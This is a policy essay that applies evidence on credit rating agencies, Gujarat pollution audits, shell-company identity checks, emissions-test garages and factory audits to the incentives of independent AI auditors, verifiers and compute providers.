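*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models an agency that rates investments as good or bad. Half of all investments are good and never default, and the rest are bad and default with probability p. The agency's private analysis is right with probability e. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency collects its rating fee only when it gives a good one.

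If an investment defaults after the agency called it good, investors can tell whether the agency lied. They then ignore it, and it loses its future profits, worth ρ today. An agency whose analysis came out bad therefore risks exposure only if the investment really is bad, which has probability e, and then defaults, which has probability p. It reports honestly if

fee < e × p × ρ

and calls every investment good if the fee is higher.

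The fee in turn depends on who is buying. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while naive investors take its ratings at face value. The numbers in this example fit the paper's formulas but are not from it. An investment returns 110, or 10 if it defaults. Bad investments default 40 per cent of the time, and the agency's analysis is right 90 per cent of the time. An unrated investment is worth 90 on average, and the issuer can sell every investor one unit at that price. Naive investors who see a good rating will buy two units at 106 each.

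If half the investors are naive, an inflated rating brings the issuer 106 per investor instead of 90. The issuer will pay up to 16 for it, so the agency stays honest only if its future profits are worth more than 16/0.36, or about 44. If 60 per cent are naive, the issuer will pay up to 37, and the agency needs about 103 in future profits to stay honest. If fewer than roughly 42 per cent are naive, the issuer gains nothing from an inflated rating.

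Bolton and colleagues expect inflated ratings mainly in booms, when more investors are naive or have less reason to do their own checks. More accurate analysis does not reliably help, because it makes lies more likely to be exposed but also makes a good rating more valuable. They concede that it is "somewhat extreme" to assume that a default lets investors identify every lie. In AI, exposure could be much rarer. A model with weak safeguards may never cause a visible accident, and if it does, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the auditor hid the problem or missed it.

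In this model ρ is fixed, so bad reports don't hurt the agency's standing until someone catches it. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, let reputation rise and fall over time. They find that reputation disciplines an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings. An agency can therefore start exploiting its reputation right after a long run of accurate ratings.

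This suggests that a large accounting firm with a small AI practice has more to lose from one dishonest AI audit than a specialist that depends on a few developers, but only if the scandal would hurt the firm's other business. The firm may also understand AI less well than the specialist.

The value of an agency's reputation also depends on conditions outside its control. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, include fee income, the likelihood of default, competition for analysts and expectations about the future among these conditions. A VoxEU column also objects that worrying about reputation is not the same as worrying about reliable ratings. An honest checker could harm its reputation by issuing a lone warning, because it looks foolish if nothing goes wrong, while a checker that joins a mistaken consensus is wrong along with many others.

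Reputation is most likely to keep a checker honest when errors are discovered quickly, the audience understands the checker's incentives, and the checker has a lot of other business to lose if it is exposed. AI auditors are new, and many have no long record to protect. They have few clients, most of them large, and the people an unsafe model might harm often did not choose the auditor.

### Shopping for a favourable rating

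Even agencies that never lie can mislead investors if issuers choose which ratings to publish. In the numerical example, an honest agency mistakes a bad investment for a good one 10 per cent of the time. If two such agencies make independent errors, the chance that at least one gives a bad investment a good rating is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. With ten agencies it is 65 per cent. The issuer can buy the favourable rating and leave the others unpublished. Sophisticated investors become suspicious when they see fewer ratings than expected, but naive investors do not.

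Bolton and colleagues find that two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one when ratings are equally honest in both cases. Competition also has mixed effects on honesty. A second good rating adds less to the price than the first, so each of two competing agencies gains less by inflating its ratings, but each probably also has less future profit to lose.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) argues that issuers have more reason to shop for ratings when their assets are complex. Agencies rate simple assets similarly, so issuers gain little by looking for a better rating, but ratings of complex assets can differ enough to make shopping worthwhile. AI safety has few agreed measures, so honest auditors could easily disagree about the same model. A developer that could commission several confidential reviews and publish only the most favorable one would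 benefit from that disagreement.

Bolton and colleagues test three remedies in their model. The first is based on an agreement that New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached with the three main rating agencies, under which issuers pay in advance, whatever the rating. This makes the agencies honest but does not stop issuers from hiding ratings they dislike. The second remedy adds a duty to publish every rating, which stops that too. The third, having investors pay, also works, though it may take more government supervision. All three may weaken an agency's reason to investigate carefully, because it earns the same fee for a careless rating.

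California's ban on fees that depend on an AI verifier's conclusion resembles the payment part of Cuomo's agreement. In the model, an agency that gives a bad rating keeps its future business. An AI developer, however, can still give next year's contract to another verifier, so the ban would do less than the payment rule does in the model.

### Illustration: an auditor with a client worth $20 million

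Suppose a client brings its auditor a profit of $2 million a year and will leave for good if it fails the audit. At a 10 per cent discount rate, that income is worth $2 million/0.10 = $20 million today. Let G be what the auditor gains from a false pass, q the probability that someone exposes it, and L the auditor's total loss if that happens. Honesty pays when

q × L ≥ G

With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, L must be at least $20 million/0.05 = $400 million. Losing this client after exposure accounts for $20 million of that, so fines, lawsuits and other lost business must make up the remaining $380 million.

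The client need not offer a bribe, because the auditor knows that a failed audit will end the relationship. Offering something extra raises G.

Scholl's opinion piece for *Transformer*, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, cites for comparison the $745,000 fine paid by Prager Metis, an accounting firm that had audited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The US Securities and Exchange Commission confirms the figure and also announced a separate settlement that brought the firm's total to $1.95 million (SEC, 2024). In the illustration, a 5 per cent chance of a $745,000 fine has an expected cost of $37,250, and even a certain fine would equal less than five months' profit from the client.

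Besides paying the fine, Prager Metis had to accept restrictions on new audit clients and hire an independent consultant to review its procedures. It may also have lost other business. The firm settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The SEC's *Complaint* (2024) alleges that Prager Metis was negligent, not that it sold its opinion. FTX had tried and failed to find an auditor before it met Prager Metis, and some of the firm's partners worried that it lacked the experience for the job. According to the complaint, the partner in charge did not understand the basic technology. Alameda Research, a trading firm also owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, owed FTX $1.2 billion, about 44 per cent of FTX's assets. For this debt, the auditors relied on management's explanation and a confirmation that Bankman-Fried had signed.

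The honesty condition does not cover this kind of failure, because an auditor has to understand a problem before it can decide whether to hide it. But the complaint shows why a client may be worth more to an auditor than its fees. In May 2022, as the firm prepared marketing for a cryptocurrency conference, the partner wrote that it needed to "leverage our relationship" with Bankman-Fried. An AI auditor could likewise use one famous developer's name to attract other developers.

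The sum changes a great deal with the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Gain from a false pass | Chance of exposure | Loss needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client can leave | $20 million | 5% | $400 million |
| Client can leave, and exposure comes ten years later | $20 million | 5% | about $1.04 billion |
| Client can leave, and exposure is much likelier | $20 million | 50% | $40 million |
| Client can neither choose nor drop the auditor | $0 | 5% | any loss above zero |
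| Client cannot choose or drop the auditor but can offer it $1 million of other work | $1 million | 5% | $20 million |

If a public body appoints the auditor and the client cannot drop it, the auditor keeps the $20 million in income whatever it reports. Even a small chance of a small penalty then makes honesty the better choice. Field experiments have tested random assignment of auditors, which works on this principle.

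A fixed term gives weaker protection if the client decides whether to renew it. At the start of a five-year term, the client's business after year five has a present value of about $12.4 million, so the auditor must still face a loss of about $248 million to stay honest. That required loss rises back towards $400 million as renewal approaches. A term that the client cannot renew avoids this, provided that the auditor cannot expect other work from the client afterwards.

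Secure income does not make an auditor diligent. Someone still has to find out whether it did its checks properly, for example by repeating a sample of them, and doing so also raises q.

### A compute provider with a large customer

For a compute provider, the sums can be far larger. Suppose a developer brings its provider $500 million in profit a year and will leave if the provider reports an unlawful training run. At the same discount rate, the customer is worth $5 billion. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, the provider profits by staying silent unless exposure would cost it more than $100 billion. If inspectors regularly compared the provider's reports with its billing records and raised the chance to 50 per cent, any loss above $10 billion would make silence unprofitable.

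Requiring every provider to report would reduce what a provider gains by staying silent, because the developer could not avoid being reported by switching providers. The developer could still build its own data centres or go abroad. A provider that only reports a customer may keep the business if the customer has nowhere else to go, but a provider that must stop serving the customer loses the income even then. If the provider also owns part of the developer, either step could reduce the value of that stake.

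### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposes deliberately making checkers compete. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed firm, and the firms would compete to find better and cheaper methods. A firm that failed to deliver the outcomes could lose its licence.

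Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, favours a version built on independent verification organizations. Scholl writes that developers who opt in would receive partial protection from some forms of liability. Freedman argues that such bodies could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics, with elected governments setting the standards and technical experts checking whether developers meet them. Scholl replies that vaccines' safety has not kept them out of politics. The comparison shows that the public may dispute a sound finding, but not that verifiers would get their findings wrong.

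Scholl's argument about incentives is stronger. Verifiers that compete for developers will do the minimum that the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as they can. He points to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which the government also recognized. A bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency, and the penalties came too late and were too small to threaten the agencies' survival. Some buyers of AI may even prefer a lightly checked product, because much of the harm from a failure would fall on others. In that case, a verifier would not lose business by being lenient.

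The threat of losing a licence is meant to prevent this, and the honesty condition shows roughly when it could. If a verifier has n clients of equal value and loses all of them along with its licence, honesty pays when q × n is at least 1. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the verifier needs at least 20 clients. Few companies train frontier models, and competition divides them among the verifiers. A verifier with five clients would need to face at least a 20 per cent chance of exposure, and to believe that the government would revoke its licence over a single false pass. Concentrating the clients in one or two verifiers would give each more to lose, but the government might then hesitate to close one. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately kept large accounting firms in business because they feared having too few left.

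Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their verifiers, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve verification. A government could still make verifiers compete on accuracy by assigning more developers to those whose earlier findings had held up best. It would then need to measure accuracy without waiting for accidents, for example by having a second team repeat a random sample of the checks.

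## Field experiments on auditors and identity checks

In 2009 and 2010, some pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat worked under rules that gave them little reason to please their clients. Researchers assigned them to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat a sample of their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares these auditors' reports with those of auditors whom the factories chose and paid.

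### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory audits for highly polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hires a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

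Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that admitted paying anything paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000. At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

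Duflo and colleagues took all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to file audits and randomly chose 233 for the new rules. The other 240 went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
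- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The quarter of auditors whose readings were furthest from the repeat measurements got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of the plants under the old rules, without warning the plants' auditors.

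Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and they placed 73 per cent between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The repeat measurements showed only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors claimed, which suggests that the auditors had made up a safe-looking number without measuring. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements supported.

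### Effects on reports and on pollution

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors still skewed their results, reporting 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat measurements.

The improvement does not seem to be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Over the two years, the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The within-firm difference is in the same direction when Duflo and colleagues also control for actual pollution, but that sample is smaller and the result is less certain.

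About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

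The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and Duflo and colleagues trace this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when its inspectors found a plant less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in over 70 per cent when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution where plants had reason to fear the regulator's response. An honest report on an AI developer might likewise change little if no authority is likely to act on it.

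### Which part of the reform worked

The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because every plant under the new rules got all three. Duflo and colleagues argue that each needs the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when they are paid from a central pool. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can take a side payment on top of the higher fee. In the honesty condition discussed earlier, assignment and central payment reduce what an auditor gains from a false pass, while repeat measurements make exposure more likely.

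Accuracy pay began a year later, which provides some separate evidence on it. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling slowly, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the pay started. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, but all the auditors in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed.

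The surprise visits may also have helped on their own. At plants under the old rules, an auditor reported more accurately if the colleges had recently repeated measurements at another of that auditor's clients. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The trial therefore supports the whole package more than any one part. Proposals to pay AI auditors from a common fund would copy only one part. The full package cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at about $7,300 but describe these figures as "far from definitive". They also warn that the effect might fade over periods longer than two years, for example if the people who repeat the measurements begin to collude with the auditors.

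### Repeating an AI audit

Pollution is relatively easy to measure twice, because a second team can use the same method at the same outlet. A pattern of large differences suggests that the first team was careless or lying. Some AI checks are similar. A second team could run the same set of questions on the same version of a model, or use the developer's records to confirm that the developer ran the safety tests it claims.

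A model's dangerous tendencies may be much harder to check with a second measurement. Whether testers can get a model to help with a weapon may depend on their skill and on how long they try, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, so two honest teams could reach opposite conclusions. Paying auditors for accuracy, as in Gujarat, could then backfire, because auditors who earn more for agreeing with a second team have a reason to use whatever standard test they expect that team to use, even if it misses the danger.

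Scale is another difference. With hundreds of plants, a 20 per cent chance of a repeat visit still meant many repeat visits. If a country had five frontier developers and audited each once a year, the same rate would mean an average of one repeat audit a year. A regulator might do better to have a second team check every important finding, if it could find two competent teams.

Random assignment would also need adjusting. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to get to know a client, as financial auditors do. A frontier developer's systems would probably take at least as long to learn as a company's books. But a longer assignment also gives the auditor more time to get close to the people it is checking.

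### Asking for an anonymous company

Governments give some intermediaries the narrower job of finding out who a customer is. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would give this job to cloud companies that sell computing power. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how firms carry out a similar duty when they sell shell companies, which do no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires that authorities be able to trace such a company to the person who controls it. In practice, tracing that person depends on whether the firm that sets up the company asks for identification.

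For the report *Global Shell Games*, researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 incorporation firms in 182 countries. The emails asked how much it would cost to set up a company and which identity documents the firm needed. To comply fully, a firm had to ask for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID. Of the replies, 48 per cent did not meet this standard, and 22 per cent asked for no identification at all.

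The basic email came from a consultant in a country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other firms, chosen at random, received versions that signalled risk, cited the rules or offered extra money. The researchers ran a separate experiment on American firms. The table gives shares of all emails sent, including those that got no reply.

| Version of the email | Offer without ID, international | Certified ID required, international | No reply, international | Offer without ID, US |
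|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% | 11.1% |
| Cites the FATF rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% | 9.8% |
| Mentions enforcement (by the tax authority in the US) | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% | 7.6% |
| Offers to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% | not tested |
| Signals corruption | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Signals terrorist financing | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% | 5.7% |

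The corruption signals were obvious. One sender lived in Uzbekistan, advised on government procurement and wanted privacy "in case of any complications down the road". International guidance calls for extra scrutiny of such customers, but firms outside the US were just as willing to sell them a company without ID and less likely to ask for certified documents. But signs of terrorist financing reduced offers without ID in both samples.

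Some firms may have screened out risky customers by ignoring them, since emails from such customers got fewer replies. But most of the silence probably had other causes, because when the researchers later asked the firms that had never replied only whether they were still in business, more than 90 per cent ignored that message too.

Citing the FATF rule made no clear difference, which suggests that ignorance of the rule was not the main problem. Mentioning FATF penalties did not significantly reduce offers without ID either, but mentioning the US tax authority reduced them from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. A likely reason is that the tax authority can pursue an American firm directly, whereas the FATF works through governments. A cloud company may also pay more attention to a regulator that can fine it than to an international standard.

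Offering extra money seems to have made some firms less strict without making outright violations more common. Fewer firms asked for certified documents, but offers of service without any ID did not increase and may have fallen.

On average, a customer would have to approach about 8 firms in rich countries to get an offer without ID, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. No firm in Jersey or the Cayman Islands made such an offer. Findley and colleagues attribute good records like these to regulation of incorporation firms, which many countries, including the United States, did not license. Countries also differ in other ways, and their laws were not assigned at random, so the comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the comparison of emails.

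The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many governments had tightened their rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10 per cent of the new requests led to an offer without ID, up from 8.7 per cent, while full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The researchers searched for firms more thoroughly the second time, so the two groups are not strictly comparable, and they conclude only that there is no sign of improvement. Several governments had meanwhile set up public registers of company owners without verifying entries such as one in Britain's register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

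### Banks

Banks might be expected to do better than small incorporation firms because they have large compliance departments and much more to lose. To test them, the researchers set up real shell companies and asked banks around the world for accounts. Some of the companies carried signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion. Poliscidata's *Global Experiment*, a summary of the resulting article, reports that the researchers sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks.

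Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that banks treated risky and harmless companies almost alike. The amount of business on offer made no difference either. The researchers suggest that banks may follow fixed routines, or "organizational scripts", whoever is asking.

This result is hard to reconcile with models in which a checker weighs the gain from lying against the risk of exposure. If a cloud company's sign-up desk also works by routine, changing what its forms require might achieve more than raising the fine. But a figure in a stranger's email is a weak test of temptation, because the bank may not believe it. A cloud company's senior managers are also likely to handle a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars themselves, and they will know exactly what it is worth.

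Identity checks matter little for the best-known AI developers, whose providers already know who they are, but they matter more when an unfamiliar company wants to rent a lot of computing power. The company's registration papers may be genuine and still not show who controls it, particularly if the firm that incorporated it never asked. But a cloud provider can also check usage and billing records, while an incorporation firm may never hear from its customer again.

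The method would transfer well to cloud companies. A regulator could send them undercover requests for computing power, vary the signs of risk at random, and record what identification each company asked for. The regulator could then tell whether each company had followed the identity rules without needing to know whether any model was dangerous.

### Bias without a bribe

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their numbers were false, but an auditor can also favour a client without realizing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

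That article is theoretical, but laboratory evidence supports part of it. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that people's judgements shifted when they had a tie to someone with an interest in the answer, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgements were consistent with their public ones, so Moore and colleagues conclude that participants believed their own biased assessments.

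If auditors behave in the same way, the threat of punishment will not fully solve the problem, because people who think they are being fair are not choosing to lie. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, makes this argument against treating biased audits as deliberate corruption. Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help either. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) cites earlier research in which disclosure made bias worse, because it gave people a moral licence to pursue their own interests.

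Nelson, another accounting scholar, did not think this justified reform, and argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was the greater risk, and that the audit industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect its own income.

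Bazerman and others had suggested that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues present their Gujarat trial as a test of whether better incentives can overcome such ties. Auditors became much more honest, but the reform also weakened the ties by taking away the plants' power to choose and pay them, and many of the false reports seemed to be simply made up. The trial therefore doesn't show whether incentives would correct a bias that the auditor hasn't noticed.

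A laboratory task leaves out much of a real audit, including colleagues who review the work and clients or investors who may sue. Review and the threat of lawsuits could reduce the bias, though colleagues who depend on the same client may share it. AI assessments also leave more room for judgement than measuring particles in a chimney. Assessors may sincerely find borderline safeguards adequate if they have spent weeks inside a developer, like its staff and hope to be invited back, or inadequate if their colleagues and funders want stricter laws.

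Paying assessors from a common fund would not remove either kind of tie. It might help more to write down what counts as a failure before testing begins, and to have people unconnected to the developer or the assessor judge the same evidence.

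## Statistics from ratings, inspections and company audits

Credit rating agencies, vehicle-testing garages, factory auditors and accounting firms have produced millions of records of checks on paying clients. Nobody assigned these checkers to clients at random, so the most useful studies use comparisons that help distinguish a lenient checker from a good client, such as two agencies' ratings of the same bond.

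### How US rules entrenched the rating agencies

American regulators first wrote private credit ratings into their rules in the 1930s, and did this much more often from the 1970s, as financial markets became more complex and volatile. A rule might allow a pension fund to hold only bonds that an agency had rated "investment grade", or make a bank keep more capital against bonds with low ratings. Regulators then did not have to judge each bond themselves. By 2004, at least eight federal statutes, about fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and regulations relied on ratings, according to Kruck.

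Only ratings from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognized counted for these purposes. Many issuers therefore needed a recognized agency's rating whether or not investors found it informative, and new agencies struggled to enter the market. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch came to hold about 95 per cent of the world market. Official use also gave investors the impression that ratings were safe to rely on.

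The rating agencies then badly underestimated the risk of the mortgage-based products at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act ordered every federal agency to remove its references to ratings and find substitutes within a year. By the end of 2016, regulators had effectively carried out only a minority of the Act's requirements on rating agencies.

Regulators had come to depend on the credit rating agencies and had no replacement ready. The Federal Reserve pointed out that supervisors did not have the resources to rate individual assets across hundreds of institutions. Banks could rate their own assets, but that would give the job to the companies being regulated. A flat rule that ignored risk would encourage banks to buy riskier assets. Deleting references to ratings from the rules would not have changed much, because investors kept asking for ratings out of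 habit and because everyone else did. Moody's revenue rose from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015.

Kruck concludes from this that regulators face a general dilemma, because they choose an intermediary for abilities they lack, and those same abilities make it hard to remove later. His history of one industry cannot show how much of the agencies' power came from official recognition, since they already had expertise and customers. But a government whose rules rely on the verdicts of two or three AI evaluators would run a similar risk. It could reduce that risk by keeping enough testing staff of its own to take over some of the work.

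### When issuers began to pay

Rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings. This became hard to sustain once cheap photocopying let subscribers share ratings with others. Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds but S&P still charged investors.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers for ratings, Moody's rated the same bond higher on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category and the gap closed. The higher rating lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

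Because Moody's ratings are the benchmark, a change that affected both agencies equally, such as a stronger economy, cannot explain the result. Jiang and colleagues also find that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or were of lower credit quality. The agency or the issuer had the most to gain from a better rating on these bonds.

Higher ratings can still be accurate, however, because an issuer may tell the agency it hires things that outsiders don't know. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reinterprets the findings of Jiang and colleagues in this way. The more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, and after the switch issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting defaults than investor-paid ones. Inside information could explain some of the rise in ratings, though it is less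 clear why the rise would be limited to the bonds with the greatest conflicts of interest. Both explanations may be partly right. An AI auditor hired by the developer could likewise be both more lenient and better informed than an outsider.

Charging investors does not remove the conflict either, because an investor who already owns a bond does not want it downgraded. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study in which participants' ratings leaned towards the paying investor's position. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were better able to scrutinize the rating.

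An agency's owners, as well as its customers, can influence its ratings. After Moody's went public in 2000, two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5 per cent of it. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) finds that between 2001 and 2010 Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these two had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The difference was larger when the shareholders had held bigger stakes for longer. Kedia and colleagues report that neither the issuers' characteristics nor better information at Moody's explains it. A cloud company that owns part of the AI developer it reports on has a more direct interest than Moody's had.

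### A third rating agency

Politicians and regulators often hoped that more competition would improve credit ratings. Fitch's growth provided a test. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to examine how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed between 1995 and 2006 as Fitch's share grew.

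When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies rated about one company in five one step higher, such as A instead of A−. The estimate falls to one in nine after controls for each company's finances and lasting differences from other companies. For individual bonds, the effect is about one in seventeen.

The ratings also became less informative. They matched bond prices less closely and were worse at separating risky companies from safe ones. In one estimate, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch had a small market share, but 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large one.

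This result seems to come from the older agencies becoming more generous. Issuers could not have produced it by hiding bad ratings, as in models of rating shopping, because Moody's and S&P rate practically all publicly issued, taxable corporate bonds in the United States and publish the rating even if the issuer refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn prefer the explanation in the reputation models, that an agency with more competition has less future profit to lose.

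Becker and Milbourn tested the main rival explanation, that Fitch grew in industries where ratings would have risen or become less reliable anyway. They found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so Fitch is unlikely to have moved into industries where defaults were hard to foresee. Ratings also rose in a test that used only the growth predictable from Fitch's position in 1995.

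Even after these checks, the claim that competition inflated corporate ratings is plausible but disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite work by Covitz and Harrison, who concluded from ratings between 1997 and 2002 that the agencies' concern for reputation outweighed their conflicts of interest.

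### Emissions tests in New York

New York State sets the price of a vehicle emissions test, which at the time was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. The test fee is small compared with the repair business that follows. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could expect to spend more than $2,200 a year on service and repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

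*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyses 28 million vehicle tests that 11,423 garages carried out from 2007 to 2010. The researchers examine whether a garage passes more cars when it has more competitors within 0.2 miles, controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this increase turned a little more than one failure in a hundred into a pass. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

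Pass rates might rise with the number of garages nearby because crowded areas have better-kept cars, or because neighbouring garages learn repair skills from each other. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at garages that serve only one organization's fleet, such as a police department's or a power company's. These garages cannot lose customers to competitors, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

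Stronger evidence comes from a difference in the test rules for older and newer cars. The garage reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes just before the test, but this also sets several indicators to "not ready" until the car has been driven for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators not ready, whereas newer cars were allowed only one. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect for the newer ones. If honest differences between neighbourhoods were the cause, they would probably have affected the newer cars too.

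Requiring one more indicator seems to have removed most of the effect of competition, but it did not necessarily make the tests honest. A mechanic could still plug the equipment into a clean car of the same make and model, and one group in Atlanta passed 1,400 bad cars this way in five months. Studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. The effect of one more competitor is small compared with those figures, so garages probably had reasons to be lenient even without a rival nearby.

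New garages reacted most strongly to competition. In their first year, their pass rates rose by about 0.29 percentage points for each competitor, compared with 0.07 for established garages. New garages with no competitor nearby, however, were stricter than average. New garages had few customers and a high chance of going out of business. If a government licensed many new AI verifiers and let developers choose among them, most would be in a similar position.

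In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The study has no comparable state without such checks, so it cannot show how much they reduced cheating.

### Factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for breaches of a code of conduct, such as unpaid overtime or blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also recorded fewer when the team had less experience or training, was all male, or included someone who had visited the supplier before.

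The result on payment fits the pattern in ratings, but the other results don't directly involve money. An inexperienced auditor may miss a false time sheet. Teams of men and women may find more because some women are more willing to describe their working conditions to another woman. Short and colleagues advise the brands that rely on these audits and the auditing firms, which can change who is on a team without changing who pays.

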